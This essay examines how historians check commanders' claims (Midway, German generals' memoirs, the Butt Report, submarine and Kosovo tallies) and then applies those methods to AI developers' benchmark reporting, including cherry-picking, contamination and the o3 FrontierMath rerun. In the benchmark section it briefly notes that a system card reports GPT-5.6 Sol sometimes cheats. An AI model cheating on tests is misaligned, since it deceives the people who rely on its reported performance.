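Fuchida's story stood in English for about half a century. StrategyPage's *Book Review* dates the first serious doubts to Gordon Prange's *Miracle at Midway* in 1982. In 2005 Parshall and Tully published *Shattered Sword*, which, according to the reviewer, showed that Fuchida had made up much of what he wrote. By then the Japanese official history had contained the correction for some thirty years, but few Western historians could read it.

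In 2010 Parshall published an article with the stated aim of discrediting Fuchida. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called the work unsound and objected to starting a historical analysis from a fixed conclusion. Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in the exchange was whether Fuchida had demanded another strike at Pearl Harbor in 1941, which bears on his general honesty. The argument about Midway does not depend on whether he lied, because *Akagi*'s landing times rule out an imminent launch even if he sincerely remembered one.

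### The German generals blame Hitler

After the Second World War, many captured German officers wrote studies of their campaigns for the US Army's historical division, especially on the fighting against the Soviet Union. Franz Halder, a former chief of the German General Staff, supervised the project. Others, including Erich von Manstein and Heinz Guderian, wrote memoirs that sold widely in English. DiNardo, in *The Falsest of Truisms*, finds that most of these works tell the same story: the German army had kept out of politics, Adolf Hitler had caused every military failure, and Heinrich Himmler's SS had committed the crimes. Neither Hitler nor Himmler could dispute this account, because both had killed themselves in 1945.

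The generals had more than their military reputations to protect. Some of their colleagues had faced trial at Nuremberg. Those who avoided trial had to get on with the new authorities in western Germany, explain away their service under the Nazis, and present themselves as experts on the Soviet army, which the Americans now thought they might have to fight. This need for experts also gave their American readers a reason to believe that Hitler had overruled them, because generals who had lost the war through their own bad judgement would be less useful.

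Blaming Hitler worked partly because he had made serious mistakes. Historians who have since criticized the generals still hold him responsible for those mistakes, but they object to blaming him for every failure. Researchers who went through the German records found that many of the generals were skilled in battle but had understood strategy no better than Hitler did.

The silence about crimes was harder to detect, because an omission leaves no false statement to refute. Someone who checked Manstein's account of a tank battle against other reports might find it accurate and then trust the rest of his account, which leaves out the murders the same army committed behind the front. When the British writer Basil Liddell Hart interviewed captured generals for a popular book, the army's part in the Holocaust never came up.

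(The device works on a small scale too. William Heath, a general in the American Revolution, had one combat command, an attack on an outpost near New York in 1777. He moved too slowly, lost control of his troops and never led men in battle again. Procknow (2016), in *Burnishing Revolutionary Reputations*, notes that Heath wrote the first memoir by any general of that army and did not use it to address the failure.)

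DiNardo lists several kinds of evidence that eventually discredited the generals' account. Gerhard Weinberg and Norman Goda showed that Hitler had secretly paid his generals large sums until the end of the war to keep them obedient, which makes it hard to call them apolitical. Weinberg and others documented the army's crimes, particularly in the east. Sönke Neitzel used transcripts of conversations secretly recorded by the generals' captors, in which the generals told each other the opposite of what they later published. The transcripts are especially damaging because the generals thought nobody else could hear them.

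Comparing two editions of a memoir could reveal that a commander had changed his account. The English version of Guderian's memoir has a paragraph, absent from the German original, crediting Liddell Hart and other British theorists with inspiring his ideas about tanks.

DiNardo places the generals' influence mainly in the first twenty years after the war, but popular historians kept repeating their accounts for much longer. The US National Archives held a huge collection of German records on microfilm, open to anyone, but many of these historians could not read German. As at Midway, the evidence was available well before most English-speaking writers used it. The generals' version has not entirely disappeared. An essay on war memoirs from the Hoover Institution points out that Manstein presented the army as innocent of Nazi atrocities, but it retells his quarrels with Hitler over strategy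 largely as Manstein told them.

### Montgomery says he had planned it that way

A commander can present a failure as a success by changing the goal afterwards. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery commanded the Allied ground forces in the Normandy landings of June 1944. According to the Hoover Institution essay, he planned to break out and take the city of Caen on the first day, but his advance soon halted. In his memoirs he wrote that he had meant all along to tie up the German armoured divisions around the city. Although the Allies won in Normandy, he refused to admit that the battle had not gone according to plan, which the essay attributes to vanity.

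According to the essay, Montgomery's account hardly stood at all, because "everybody knew" what the plan had been. That is weaker evidence than the flight records for Midway. A commander may well have several aims, and when the main one fails, he can honestly remember a lesser one as more important than it was. Colleagues' memories can't settle how much weight he gave each aim beforehand, so a historian needs dated orders and briefings from before the landing. If Caen appears in them as the first day's objective, Montgomery can still argue that drawing in the German tanks was useful, but not that it was the plan.

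Caesar may have done the same at Gergovia. He writes that he told his officers what he wanted done, but doesn't tell the reader what that was. Two chapters later he says he achieved it. The Roman history website Imperium Romanum notes that he began large earthworks as soon as he reached the town and seized a neighbouring hill for a second camp, which looks like preparation for a siege. It concludes that he probably did try to take Gergovia. This is an inference from his behaviour, and he might have given up on a siege before the attack. Because he didn't tell the reader his aim beforehand, nobody can show that he missed it.

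### Lee's officers run the journal

Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1948, more or less as a joke, that all parties would do better to leave the past to history, especially as he proposed to write that history himself. A group of defeated American officers had already shown how well writing their own history could work.

Former Confederate officers founded the Southern Historical Society in 1868, three years after losing the American Civil War, and in 1876 it began publishing a series of *Papers* about the war. By the end of that decade, DiNardo writes, officers associated with Robert E. Lee's Army of Northern Virginia controlled both the society and the *Papers*. The best known were Jubal Early and William Nelson Pendleton. Lee was dead, and they set out to make a saint of him and to ruin James Longstreet, one of Lee's senior generals, who had criticized him in print.

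The German generals blamed their dead superior, whereas Lee's officers defended theirs and blamed a colleague, Longstreet. Longstreet was still alive and answered them in a memoir, but it did him little good against opponents who had a regular publication. Early and Pendleton had lost a war and lived in a devastated region. Their standing depended heavily on how people remembered the army they had served in, and if Lee had made no mistakes, its defeat needed some other explanation.

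They also faced little competition, because none of the men who had commanded the Union's main eastern army published a memoir in those years. Fire destroyed George McClellan's manuscript in 1881, and a collection of George Meade's letters came out only in 1913, four decades after his death. Meade had beaten Lee at Gettysburg in 1863, but DiNardo complains that people still speak of it as the battle Lee lost.

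This account lasted for more than a century. It influenced Douglas Southall Freeman, whose four-volume biography of Lee appeared in 1934 and 1935, and through Freeman a generation of popular historians. Writers on Longstreet were almost entirely hostile until the last few decades, and DiNardo does not credit any single discovery with changing their minds. The damage he dwells on most is that historians wrote much more about Lee's campaigns in the east, where the Confederates did best, than about the west, where they did badly. No document could correct this, because every one of those books could be accurate and someone who read them all would still get the wrong impression of the war.

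A commander who doesn't own a journal can still clear his name if the right people judge him. Very few generals of the American Revolution wrote memoirs, but according to Procknow they routinely asked for courts-martial after a defeat. Arthur St. Clair asked for one after abandoning Fort Ticonderoga without a fight, and fellow officers cleared him. Their verdict may have been right, but they had a reason to be lenient, since any of them might one day need the same leniency.

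### Commanders who admitted mistakes

Some commanders blamed themselves instead. The Japanese drove Field Marshal William Slim's troops out of Burma in 1942, and Slim wrote in his memoir, *Defeat into Victory*, that they had outmanoeuvred, outfought and outgeneralled him. The Hoover Institution essay describes him as extremely candid throughout. In a typical passage, Slim says that a general in doubt should choose the bolder course, and reproaches himself for not having done so. He wrote that a soldier could take comfort in having done his duty, but that a general's duty was to win. He had a lot of bad luck, and his supplies were poor because London gave Burma the lowest priority, but he used neither as an excuse.

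Ulysses Grant, who led the Union armies to victory in the Civil War, wrote in his memoirs that he had always regretted the last assault at Cold Harbor, Virginia, in 1864, which failed with heavy casualties. When he wrote them, he had served two terms as president and was dying. DiNardo notes that his purpose was to rescue his family's finances.

Historians give extra credit to admissions against interest like these. But by the time Slim and Grant published theirs, neither had much left to lose. Slim had returned to Burma and won, as readers know from his title. His early mistakes help the story, because they show how much he learned. He would have risked far more by writing the same sentences to his superiors in 1942, when they could have dismissed him. He also mostly confessed to a lack of boldness, which soldiers forgive more readily than wasted lives. Grant's admission is more serious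 in that respect, because he regretted an attack that killed his own men for nothing.

Safety does not fully explain why some commanders admitted mistakes and others did not, so character must account for some of the difference. Montgomery was as secure as Slim. He too had won, and he went on to become the professional head of the British Army, yet the essay says that he was too vain ever to admit a mistake. His memoirs harmed his reputation, while Slim's candour seems to have improved his. If admitting mistakes carried so little risk for victorious generals, and could even help their reputations, it is odd that more of them did not do it.

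The best evidence would come from commanders who admitted serious mistakes while they could still be punished for them, and famous memoirs are a poor place to look for it. In a memoir based on his diary of the war of 1870–71, which France lost, the French officer Léonce Patry described running away in one of his first skirmishes. No later victory made up for it, and he wrote because he expected another war and wanted the French to do better. He is only a partial example, because he was a lieutenant and his panic did not lose a campaign.

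An admission therefore deserves more credit the earlier it comes and the more it harms the writer. It also deserves more credit if it concerns the failure that other people complain about, rather than a smaller one that the writer has chosen. An honest passage about one battle is not evidence that the next chapter is honest too. Manstein, for example, wrote accurately about tanks but kept silent about murder.

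Without the names and battles, the five devices are as follows, each with the evidence most likely to expose it.

1. People lower down did it. The leader gave the right orders, and others ignored or misunderstood them. Look for the orders as issued, and for signs that they reached the people blamed.
2. It almost worked. Success was very close, and bad luck prevented it. Look for logs that show how much still had to happen.
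3. Someone who cannot answer is to blame, and the account is silent about anything that can't be pinned on them. Look for what the writers said in private, and for records of the events they left out.
4. The result was the aim all along. The writer changes the goal to fit what happened. Look for a statement of the goal that dates from before the event.
5. The people under judgement control the record. They write it, edit it or choose who will judge them. Look for records kept by someone else, and for subjects that get much less attention than they should.

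## Checking battle claims against evidence the claimant does not control

Orders and logs from a commander's own side can expose a bad excuse. They are less useful for checking a claim to have sunk a ship or hit a factory, because the best evidence is usually in the enemy's files or on the seabed. Historians therefore look for independent evidence, such as a photograph, a wreck or the enemy's list of losses.

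Historians begin by deciding what counts as a loss, and over what period. A bomb may break a tank's track or burn the tank out, and only the burnt-out tank is permanently lost. They then try to match each claim to a particular loss by time, place and type. Comparing totals is quicker, but it can hide errors because a false claim and an unclaimed loss cancel each other out. Matching also reveals duplicate claims. Before treating an unmatched claim as false, historians have to consider whether the enemy's records might have missed the loss. Dividing claims by losses is worthwhile only after these checks.

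### Night photographs and the Butt Report

Early in the Second World War, RAF Bomber Command lost up to half the aircraft on some daylight raids, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and it came to rely on bombing at night. Headquarters then had little except the crews' reports to show where their bombs had landed. Night cameras could have helped check these reports, but Bomber Command had only 13 in December 1940, though it had about 200 by the following September.

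By the summer of 1941 there were enough photographs to check the crews' claims properly. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, gave the job to David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist. *Opening of the Strategic Offensive*, part of the British official history, describes his method. Butt took 633 photographs from raids in June and July, read the written summaries of the same operations, and compared where the aircraft had been with where the crews thought they were. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. This standard was generous, because a circle of that size covers more than 75 square miles and a crew that bombed a field could still be counted as successful.

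| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

Some histories give Butt's overall result as one in five instead of one in three. Both figures are right, but one in five counts all the aircraft sent, while one in three counts only those that reported an attack. About a third of the bombers that set out never reported an attack, because they had turned back, failed to find the target or met the enemy first. So of every 90 aircraft sent, about 60 reported an attack and 20 of those came within five miles of the target. Twenty out of 60 is one in three, which shows how far to believe a crew that says it bombed the target. A commander planning the next raid needs the share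 of all aircraft sent, which is 20 out of 90, or slightly more than one in five.

Even a corrected figure can be made too favorable as it passes up the chain of command, and Churchill soon misstated what Butt had measured. In late September he wrote that only a quarter of British bombs hit their targets, so perfect accuracy would make the bomber force four times as strong. Butt had found that one in four attacking aircraft got within five miles of a target in Germany, and he had not tried to find out how many of them hit anything.

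Bomber Command's leaders disliked Butt's report. Air Marshal Sir Richard Peirse, the commander-in-chief, wrote that crews this inaccurate could not have done the damage they were known to have done. But much of the encouraging news about damage came from the crews themselves, or from travellers who had reached Sweden or Switzerland. Butt's figures were also not far from Peirse's own estimate, made in October 1940, that only one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter raids attacked the main target, and one in five on longer raids.

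Other objections were better. The weather in June and July had been poor, the photographs covered only about a tenth of the flights, and crews had taken nearly half of them at times other than the bombing. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, a senior officer at Bomber Command, suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who later took over the command, thought they gave them to their best crews, which would mean the true results were even worse than Butt had found.

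Later evidence answered most of this. Bomber Command's own research section reviewed the three months after the report and found that only 15 percent of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target, according to an unsigned history blog, *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015). Crews who claimed to have bombed Cologne between June 1941 and February 1942 reported dropping about 6,600 high-explosive bombs and 147,000 incendiaries on the city. *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter of an RAF history, compares these figures with unusually full German records, which list 1,100 high-explosive bombs and 12,000 incendiaries, or about a sixth and a twelfth of the numbers claimed. The Germans may well have missed some incendiaries, which were small and could burn out unnoticed, but high-explosive bombs are hard to overlook, and Cologne was one of the easier cities to find.

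Butt's photographs came from the RAF's own cameras, so they were not independent of the RAF. But the crews could not alter what the film had recorded, and Butt did not work for Bomber Command. That was enough independence for a dispute about the crews' reports, but it did not help the public. *Toward the Offensive* acknowledges that while the Air Staff worked on the problem, "complacent publicity" kept everyone happy.

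### American submarines and the missing 2,600 ships

In January 1943 the heads of the US Army and Navy set up the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee to establish which enemy ships had gone down and what had sunk them. According to the foreword to its report, *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947), the committee's four Navy and three Army members agreed unanimously on every loss they listed. This was a useful safeguard because a ship credited to a submarine could not also be credited to the Army's bombers, so members from the rival services had some reason to question each other's claims. The committee used prisoners' statements, captured documents, Allied intelligence and photographs, along with lists from Japan's navy ministry and its shipowners.

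Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, claimed that American submarines had sunk about 4,000 Japanese vessels totalling 10 million tons. According to Alden, the committee allowed 1,392 ships and 5.6 million tons. By these figures, the submariners seemed to have claimed nearly three ships for every one they sank.

Much of the gap arises because the committee left out merchant ships of less than 500 tons, while the submarine force counted everything down to the smallest sampan. Lockwood's figure of 4,000 ships may also mistakenly include ships that were only damaged. He probably relied on a list of attacks compiled by the force's own analysts, which has 2,662 ships sunk, totalling 10.75 million tons, and another 1,005 damaged. His tonnage is close to the list's total for ships sunk, but his number of ships is closer to the 3,667 sunk or damaged.

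| Comparison | Claimed | Confirmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood's ships against the committee's | about 4,000 | 1,392 | 2.9 |
| Lockwood's tonnage against the committee's | about 10 million | 5.6 million | 1.8 |
| Ships sunk on the analysts' list against the committee's | 2,662 | 1,392 | 1.9 |
| Torpedo attacks that sank a ship, matched one by one | 1,821 | 1,231 | 1.5 |

The last row is the fairest test of the captains, because it uses the same definition of success for both counts. Alden and a colleague, Craig McDonald, searched for each victim on the analysts' list in Japanese records and in wartime decrypts of Japanese radio messages. Of 4,243 torpedo attacks, the list counted 2,668 as successes, including those that only damaged a ship. Alden found that 971 of these had missed, and that 116 attacks listed as misses had hit something. The corrected total is 1,813. Comparing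 only the totals would show an error of 855, but the list was wrong about at least 1,087 attacks.

Matching also showed that claims of damage were less reliable than claims of sinking. When a captain said he had sunk a ship, it had sunk 71 percent of the time, but when he said he had damaged one, the attack had missed altogether 65 percent of the time. Damage was harder to judge because the evidence for it was often only a noise, whereas a sunken ship disappears.

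Lockwood accepted the committee's figures but suggested that any ship it refused to count as sunk had probably been damaged. Alden tested this reasonable guess and found that captains who mistakenly claimed a sinking had damaged the ship in fewer than three in ten cases and missed it in the rest.

The Navy could have corrected many of the claims during the war. Its best check was the decrypts, which confirmed some sinkings and showed that other ships had escaped untouched. But the decrypts were so secret that apparently even the analysts who compiled the list did not see them.

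Corrections could also raise a claim. In November 1944 the submarine *Archerfish* sank an aircraft carrier that American intelligence did not know about, and the Navy at first credited her captain with a smaller ship. The committee raised the claim after the war, when Japanese evidence identified the sunken ship as the giant carrier *Shinano*. A reviewer who trusts existing intelligence too much can reject a true claim because it is surprising.

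The committee also made mistakes. Alden found that it left out valid sinkings, in addition to the small ships it excluded on purpose, and HistoryNet notes that it missed some larger vessels too. Its total for ships sunk by submarines is also uncertain. HistoryNet gives 201 warships and 1,113 merchant ships, a total of 1,314, which is 78 fewer than the total Alden gives, and neither explains the difference.

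The choice of what to count had a larger effect than any of these errors. The committee counted ships and tonnage but not the people on board, so its tables could not show how many soldiers had drowned. It became possible to estimate that number some sixty years later, when McDonald added passenger losses from translated Japanese sources to the 2009 edition of his and Alden's book. HistoryNet puts the number of Japanese soldiers killed by American submarines at 97,342 or more.

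### The 468 submarines Japan did not sink

Japan's claims about American submarines were much less accurate. After the surrender, Japanese officials gave the US Navy a list of 468 "positive" sinkings. According to the US Navy Department Library, the Navy lost 52 submarines from all causes, or one for every nine claimed.

Fifty-two is too many for a fair comparison, because it includes a collision off Panama, a training accident at Pearl Harbor, two submarines lost in the Atlantic and four that ran aground. The Navy thought enemy action directly caused at most 41 of the losses, which puts the ratio at 11. But those 41 include five submarines that disappeared for unknown reasons and between seven and eight that probably struck mines. (The Navy divided some doubtful cases between two causes.) The Japanese list was a list of attacks, and attacks by ships, aircraft and submarines account for only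 28.5 of the losses. On that basis, Japanese forces claimed about 16 submarines for each one they sank.

According to a note attached to the list, its compilers had already removed attacks with uncertain dates or places, and from about July 1943 investigators had gradually begun to look into claims more strictly. The compilers included earlier claims without further investigation.

Submarine sinkings are particularly hard to count because a submarine disappears after an attack whether or not it has sunk, and a surviving crew has every reason to stay quiet. The US Navy said nothing publicly about submarine operations, so the Japanese did not learn from newspapers that a submarine they claimed to have sunk had returned home. According to the Navy's account, Japanese escorts often accepted flimsy evidence of a kill and left, and the submarine then surfaced and escaped. The Navy wrote that account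 as the victor and with scorn for Japanese seamanship, but it hardly needed enemy evidence to know which of its own submarines had not returned.

The list also left out real successes. The Japanese took prisoners from seven American submarines, which should be good proof of a sinking, but only four attacks on the list mention prisoners. The U.S. Navy believed that two Japanese destroyers sank the submarine *Grampus* in March 1943, but both destroyers sank soon afterwards, before they could report it. Historians with only the Japanese records would miss that sinking and count hundreds that never happened.

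### Kosovo's tanks

After 1945 the winners could demand their enemies' files. NATO was in a weaker position after it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop the violence in Kosovo. The Yugoslav government stayed in power, and its army left the province with its equipment. Within a year there were four different counts of the army's losses from the bombing.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
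|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The two official Western counts of tanks differ by 27, but a bigger problem is that neither is a count of wrecks. *Air Operation*, a chapter of a study of the war by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines both. The Defense Department's chart did not show whether its 120 tanks had been destroyed, damaged or only attacked, although the defence secretary, William Cohen, spoke of destruction when he presented it. NATO's 93 were "successful strikes", meaning that at least two sources agreed that an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target.

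Rebecca Grant defended NATO's method in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). Analysts started with almost 2,000 reports from pilots, accepted only those with a second source, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or an air controller's report, and threw out nearly half. They also looked for repeated strikes on the same vehicle and identified 25 hits on decoys. Grant had consulted for the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, so she was not a neutral judge, but the work was careful by the standards of earlier wars. Its weakness was its definition of a valid claim, because two sources could agree that a bomb had hit something that looked like a tank even if the army had not lost one.

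Investigators in Kosovo found 26 wrecks in the tank category, leaving 67 successful strikes with no wreck. Grant's explanation is that the Yugoslavs had ten days to withdraw, used about a hundred heavy transporters, and took damaged vehicles with them, weeks before the survey began in July. Brigadier General John Corley, who presented NATO's figures, also reported extensive evidence that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment.

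John Barry, who had reported the low figures for *Newsweek*, rejected this in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wrote that investigators had visited virtually every place where a pilot claimed a kill, and that the Air Force had been explaining missing wrecks by saying the enemy removed them ever since Normandy. RAND gives him some support. One NATO team found none of the drag marks that towing a disabled vehicle would leave. Near Mount Pastrik, where a pilot had described a B-52 bomber destroying quite a few vehicles, the team found neither wrecks nor fragments, and transporters explain missing fragments much less easily than a missing tank.

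*Newsweek*'s figure of 14 destroyed tanks, taken from the investigators' data, is very close to the Yugoslav army's 13. Agreement between opposing sides is usually strong evidence, but the Yugoslav general who gave the figure of 13 also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when NATO had lost two to enemy fire. As a defeated general, he also had reasons to give a low figure for his tank losses. A count of wrecks is also bound to be low if the army took its damaged tanks home.

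RAND weighed these counts along with evidence from international arms inspections and concluded that the damage was relatively modest. That seems right, though the range between 26 wrecks and 93 strikes is still wide. A reliable list of the tanks Yugoslavia owned before and after the war would narrow that range more than any further study of pilots' reports.

The pilots also helped check their own claims. One of them, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalls giving an investigating team a detailed description of the vehicles he had attacked, and later standing beside NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, when Clark released the revised figures. The team needed his help to find the sites, but it would have been better if he had not also appeared with Clark.

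### Claims that could not be true

For many battles no enemy record survives, but a historian can still test whether a claim was possible. Hans Delbrück, a German historian who had fought as a lieutenant in the war of 1870–71, specialised in this. According to Theatrum Belli's *La méthode « Delbrück-Kromayer »*, a French essay on his work, he first applied ordinary textual criticism, then checked the texts against roads, food, drinking water and marching speeds.

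Delbrück's best-known target was the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote that King Xerxes of Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC with an army of millions. A rough calculation shows why that number is wrong. Two million men marching four abreast, with two metres between ranks, would form a column 1,000 kilometres long, even without carts or mules. At 25 kilometres a day, the column would take 40 days to pass a given spot. Delbrück calculated that the head of the Persian column would have reached Athens before the tail had left Asia.

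This kind of argument requires no other witness and is very hard to rebut, but it doesn't show how large the army was. An army of 200,000 might also have been too big to feed, and even if an army of 50,000 was feasible, Xerxes might have brought a different number.

The results also depend on what the historian assumes. Delbrück quarrelled over the battle of Sellasia in 222 BC with Johannes Kromayer, who had surveyed the battlefields in Greece. Kromayer's survey showed that Delbrück had relied on a faulty description of the ground, and Delbrück conceded the point. But he objected that Kromayer had compared the Spartan king's position with that of an Austrian general in 1866. A hillside that suits men with rifles may be useless to men with spears, so a move that looks impossible to a modern officer may have been sensible at the time, or the reverse. Critics noticed that Delbrück could also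 be inconsistent, accepting high figures for the battle of Cannae with few questions but stubbornly rejecting the reported sizes of medieval armies.

N. Whatley looked at the whole enterprise in *On the Possibility of Reconstructing Marathon and Other Ancient Battles* (1964), which he had first read to an audience of classicists in 1920. He identified five aids that historians used to fill the gaps in ancient accounts:

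1. The geography of the battlefield.
2. Deductions from supposedly universal principles of strategy and tactics.
3. Logic, used mostly to rule out the impossible.
4. A combination of the first three with what ancient authors wrote about other periods.
5. A thorough study of the armies themselves, including their weapons, recruitment, organization and officers.

Whatley thought that historians had inexcusably neglected the study of the armies. This study is also the best protection against Kromayer's mistake, because someone who knows how far a Spartan could throw a javelin has less need to draw on the warfare of 1866. But all five methods work better for rejecting an account than for establishing one. A map can prove that cavalry did not charge up a cliff, but it usually leaves several other routes possible and can't show which one the cavalry took.

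Tests of possibility are also useful for modern wars, particularly during the fighting, when the enemy's records are out of reach. Soviet claims for the air battle over Kursk in 1943 eventually exceeded the number of aircraft the Germans had flying there. That is grounds for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than Delbrück's calculation about the Persians, because an air force replaces its losses and over several weeks can lose more aircraft than it started with. A fair limit has to include those replacements. German loss records do discredit the Soviet figures, because the claims for the first four days were nine times the recorded losses.

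A claim can also pass the test and still be badly wrong. American gunners claimed 56 fighters over Lille, for instance, which was just within British intelligence's limit of 60.

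## How developers report test scores, and what reruns show

Someone who doubts an AI model's benchmark score can, in principle, rerun the test, which should make scores easier to check than battle claims and riskier to exaggerate. But a score depends on many choices the developer makes before, during and after the test, and a rerun is a fair check only if the person doing it knows those choices.

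### From test run to headline

The developer first chooses which benchmark scores to publish. It can test a model on dozens of benchmarks and publish only the good scores, and every number in the table will be correct. Armies similarly choose what to count, as the Americans did with enemy dead in Vietnam. A developer who chooses after seeing the scores is more like Montgomery, who said after he knew how the battle in Normandy had gone that his aim had been to tie up the German tanks.

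Benchmarks also differ in quality, and rerunning a bad one produces another unreliable score. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks and tests models on them, launched a programme of benchmark audits in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*). In the next issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new verdicts. One benchmark passed and three had flaws, and the reviewers lacked the information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flaws are.

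The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary from run to run. A developer can allow the model one try at each problem, or allow eight and count the problem as solved if any succeeds. It can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites that paper as finding that companies have sometimes tested multiple variants of a model to fit it to a particular benchmark.

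Picking the highest-scoring version raises the reported score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each version's score up or down by about two points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about three points above the versions' true level. If the developer publishes that score, a rerun of the same version will probably score lower.

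Commanders cannot fight the same battle ten times and report the best result, but they can leave failures out of a success rate, for example by counting only the bombers that reported an attack rather than all those sent. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that in AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator.

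To count failures as well as successes, they fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance and gave five AIs the same budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent), and the other four AIs solved none. A correct proof is correct however many attempts failed before it, so these results don't cast doubt on the successes that companies have announced, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI announced in May 2026. But readers who see only the successes can't tell how often an AI's attempts succeed.

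A developer also decides how much computing power to use. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), an independent project, gave five AI systems ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A harness is the software around a model that sets it tasks, gives it tools and manages its attempts. The press release was headed "up to 9/10", which was accurate but left out that ProofCouncil had cost more than fifty times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone to solve two more problems. The heading is like a military despatch that announces the capture of a town without saying how many men and shells it took. To its credit, First Proof included the costs in the same press release.

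Test questions can leak into the text a developer uses to train a model. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, whether or not the developer intended this. The closest military parallel is a peacetime exercise in which one commander has seen the umpire's script. Battle has no equivalent, because an enemy doesn't circulate its plans beforehand. An ordinary rerun cannot detect this problem, because the same model will recall the same answers when somebody else asks the questions.

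Developers also choose which rivals to put in the table. McCaslin and colleagues report that companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Even current scores may not be comparable. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), the newsletter writer Marie looked at a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 at agentic coding and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe the ranking, because the companies had published very little about the harnesses, prompts and methods behind their scores.

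In 1941, the RAF compared unchecked claims of victories with properly counted losses. A developer's comparison of its own model with a competitor's is uneven in a similar way, because the developer knows how to get the best out of its own model and has little reason to work as hard on the other.

Finally, qualifiers disappear between the technical report and the headline. This is the closest parallel with battle claims, which lost their qualifiers in Roosevelt's broadcast about Lille and Churchill's summary of the Butt Report. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it led with a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the score as 88.8, against 88.0 for the company's previous model, and notes that, according to the system card, the model sometimes cheats. The 0.8-point lead was also small, since on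 a test with 100 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 88 by as much as three points between runs.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath rerun

The best-documented rerun of a disputed score concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built and kept mostly unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model it had not yet released. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every other model on offer scored below 2 percent, while OpenAI got over 25 percent with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". He meant that o3 had used a lot of computing while working on its answers, so he was comparing an unreleased model run on heavy computing with products that anyone could buy.

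OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, which was about 10 percent.

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Result published | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Model | o3 before release | o3 as released |
| Harness and computing | "Aggressive" settings for the higher score, otherwise undisclosed | Possibly a weaker harness and less computing |
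| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | 290 |
| Score | Over 25 percent, with a lower figure of about 10 | About 10 percent |

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized the released version of the model for cost and general usefulness, so its scores might differ from the demonstration's, Candid.Technology reported.

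The different problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If those 180 problems were all in the later set of 290, a model that solved the same 45 and failed everything else would score 15.5 percent. Epoch had by then made ten of its problems public and excluded them from the test. Even if all ten were among the 45 that o3 had solved, it would still have 35 correct answers, or 12 percent. This calculation assumes Epoch dropped no other problems, but it suggests that the model, the harness or the amount of computing also made a difference.

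Differences in harness and computing could easily have been enough to explain the gap between the reported score and the rerun. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from before o3's release, gives scores for a smaller model, o3-mini on its high setting. It solved 20 percent of the problems with eight tries, and 32 percent when it could run Python code. Epoch's test of the same model gave 11 percent.

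OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 in December, and that score matched Epoch's. Anyone who went back to the company's original results could have found both numbers. The company said nothing false, and Chen mentioned the settings, but he chose the higher number for the livestream and other people then repeated it without the qualifier. In the summary in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI had simply claimed that o3 solved more than 25 percent of the problems. Dividing 25 by 10 gives something that looks like an overclaim ratio of 2.5, but it isn't one, because the two numbers may both be correct for different versions of the model under different conditions. A fairer complaint is that customers heard about a performance they could not buy. (Meta admitted to something similar in the same period, having promoted scores from a version of a model that it had not made available to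 developers.)

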